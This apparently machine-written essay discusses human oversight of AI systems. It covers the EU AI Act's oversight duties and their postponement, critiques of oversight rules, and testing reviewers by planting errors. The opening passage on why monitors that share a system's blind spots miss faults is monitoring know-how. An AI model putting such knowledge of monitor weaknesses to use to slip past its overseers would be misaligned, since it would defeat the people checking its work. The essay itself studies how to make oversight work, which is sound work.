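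When the judge shares the system's mistakes, the number of faults that human reviewers can catch depends on which outputs they read. Suppose a system commits 100 faults. Sixty are ordinary, and the judge flags 80% of them. The other 40 come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, and it flags 10% of those. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can therefore catch at most 52 faults (48 + 4). If they also read a random 1% of the outputs that the judge passed, they will see, on average, about one more fault for every 200 the system commits. Over many months this is enough to reveal a recurring misunderstanding, but it will rarely stop a particular mistaken refund or deletion in time.

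## Whether legal duties of human oversight make the checking effective

Random samples and approval prompts work only if the people who check have the time, skill and authority to do it properly. A company in a hurry to release products may not provide these unless a law obliges it to. The main example of such a law is the European Union's AI Act. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

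### Which systems are covered, and from when

The Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and migration. The second is systems that are products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices or lifts, or that are safety components of those products. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The recruitment tool that marked an applicant down for a career gap would be in the first group. A coding agent doing ordinary programming appears to be in neither, so these duties probably don't apply to most of the approval prompts researchers have studied.

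These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

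The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what "human oversight" means in practice. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

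The new duties apply to systems put on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment firm could therefore keep using a tool released in early 2027 for years without any of these duties applying.

### What the Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. In the recruitment example, the software company is the provider and the recruitment firm is the deployer.

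According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable that person "to remain aware" of automation bias.

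Article 14 sets out a specific procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement counts as disproportionate under the law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them, so the rejected applicant would at least know that software had processed her application.

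This list doesn't include time. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a firm could train a recruiter, authorise her to overrule the software, and then give her 500 applications a day to review. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the text leaves this unclear.

After the sale, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is to learn from experience and correct problems in time. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the Commission's *Article 72* page. Article 14's human oversight requirement is one of these, so a provider should in principle be collecting evidence on whether people can still oversee its system effectively.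 Much of that evidence would have to come from deployers, since they employ the overseers.

### Awareness is not a catch rate

None of these articles sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they do catch. A recruiter who knows about automation bias may still accept a bad ranking, just as very experienced radiologists were still misled by wrong suggestions.

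Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as a duty to send a notice, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They also find that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, working conditions and the choice of overseers, which deployers control. Article 26, which covers deployers' duties, doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers have to deal with the causes they control.

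Enforcing the duty would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely proves bias. A recruiter who wrongly confirms a rejection might have made the same mistake without the software. Proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and running an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of an overseer's decisions. If the records showed that a recruiter confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, they would probably be enough evidence without an experiment.

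In some cases nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which the provider promises that women will be selected at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, which breaks the promise. But selecting one more woman would have raised it to 100%, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the system is unfair, and the firm may reasonably decide that it was not. An overseer who let this result pass did not necessarily make a mistake. EU anti-discrimination law, which the overseer must also respect, relies more on the context of the case than on such statistics.

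### The objection that oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a more basic criticism. (Gaube and colleagues date this argument to 2022, when a journal published it.) Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State allows some government use of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

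Green finds that policymakers rarely cite evidence that such rules work. Most research, in his reading, suggests that people cannot reliably do what the rules expect of them. He understands why governments like the rules, which seem to combine the consistency of software with officials' ability to respond to a particular person's circumstances.

If that is right, the rules can even do harm. An agency may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected, because it believes a human will correct the errors.

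Green's objection is strongest where an agency counts on human review to make an unreliable system acceptable. In an invented example, an agency's existing procedure wrongly refuses 2 in every 100 eligible applicants for a benefit, and new software would wrongly refuse 5. The agency buys the software because it assumes that reviewers will reverse 80% of those refusals, leaving 1. If reviewers reverse only 20%, 4 in 100 are wrongly refused, twice as many as before. But if the old procedure had wrongly refused 6, the software would be an improvement even at that lower reversal rate. Green accepts that algorithms can sometimes predict more accurately than public servants.

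The EU's older data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gives an organisation a reason to add a human to the process, however little that person does. The AI Act avoids this particular problem. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the Act, according to Legal 500, involving a human doesn't by itself stop a system from being high-risk. The provider must also meet separate requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management. A deployer therefore can't use human reviewers to escape the other rules, though it can still trust those reviewers too much.

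### What the duties could secure

The best reply to Green is that a law can remove the causes of many oversight failures. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital would be breaking it by forbidding radiologists to override its software, as would a firm that assigns oversight to an untrained intern.

Whether the law goes further depends on the word "effectively" in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider would have to check whether its measures had any effect, and a warning that nobody heeds would not comply. No court has applied this interpretation, because the duties are not yet in force.

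It would bring the Act fairly close to what Green wants. He proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. Without that evidence, the agency should not use the algorithm in that way. An agency that has the evidence would still need public review and approval before it could start, which the AI Act does not require.

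The Omnibus has slightly loosened the Act's requirement on staff training. The Act originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. This rule covers staff in general, while Article 26 sets a separate requirement for overseers of high-risk systems.

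### Evidence from practice

The Act's oversight duties do not apply until December 2027, so there is no field evidence on whether they work. Langer and colleagues listed the effect of such requirements in practice among the questions researchers still had to study.

Some evidence on monitoring and incident reporting comes from other industries. These practices resemble the duties in Article 72 more than those in Article 14. Stein and Dunlop report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that a duty to collect data helps when someone is able and obliged to act on it, but it does not show that a person can reliably correct a machine's decisions one at a time.

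To measure what the law adds, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without the duty. The exemption for older systems may allow this, because after December 2027 some firms will use recruitment tools covered by the Act while others use similar tools that are exempt. Firms that keep old software may differ in other ways, so the comparison would be imperfect. It would also be of little use unless both groups recorded how many errors their overseers caught.

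### How to make the duty testable

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has received training, has been told about automation bias, and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a firm could tick every box while its overseers catch almost nothing. The auditor can instead watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and correctly override them. That requires people who know how to run such studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often a firm should repeat the test after the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

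Planting errors is one practical way to run the empirical test, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The recruitment firm could add fictional applicants to the recruiter's normal work, some of them marked down for a career gap in breach of the firm's policy. The firm knows the right answers in advance, and no real applicant suffers if she misses an error. Planted errors should be rare, or she will look harder than usual. They should also appear late in the day, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer commands as their sessions went on.

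The number of planted cases can be modest. If the true catch rate is about 80%, the number needed to measure it to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 246 planted applications. A recruiter who handles 100 applications a day, one of them planted, would reach 61 in about three months. A team of ten would reach 61 in just over a week, but the result would describe the team as a whole rather than any one member.

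The firm would also have to report how often overseers reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that pressure to prevent automation bias could push people into overruling the software too often, and a recruiter who overrules everything has a catch rate of 100%. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and overseers correct 60% of those errors but also wrongly overturn 3% of the correct results. The final error rate is

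0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 4.85%

The firm could truthfully report that its overseers catch most errors, yet applicants would be hardly better off than with no oversight at all. (These rates are also invented.)

Planted errors work best for testing whether reviewers catch clear breaches of a written rule. The provider could supply test cases for these breaches with the product, so small firms wouldn't have to design their own studies. Planted errors can't settle disputes about fairness where there is no agreed right answer, or reveal a bias that shows only across thousands of decisions.

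The Act already requires the Commission to publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first oversight duties apply. The template could include fields for the share of planted errors that overseers catch and the share of correct outputs that they overturn.
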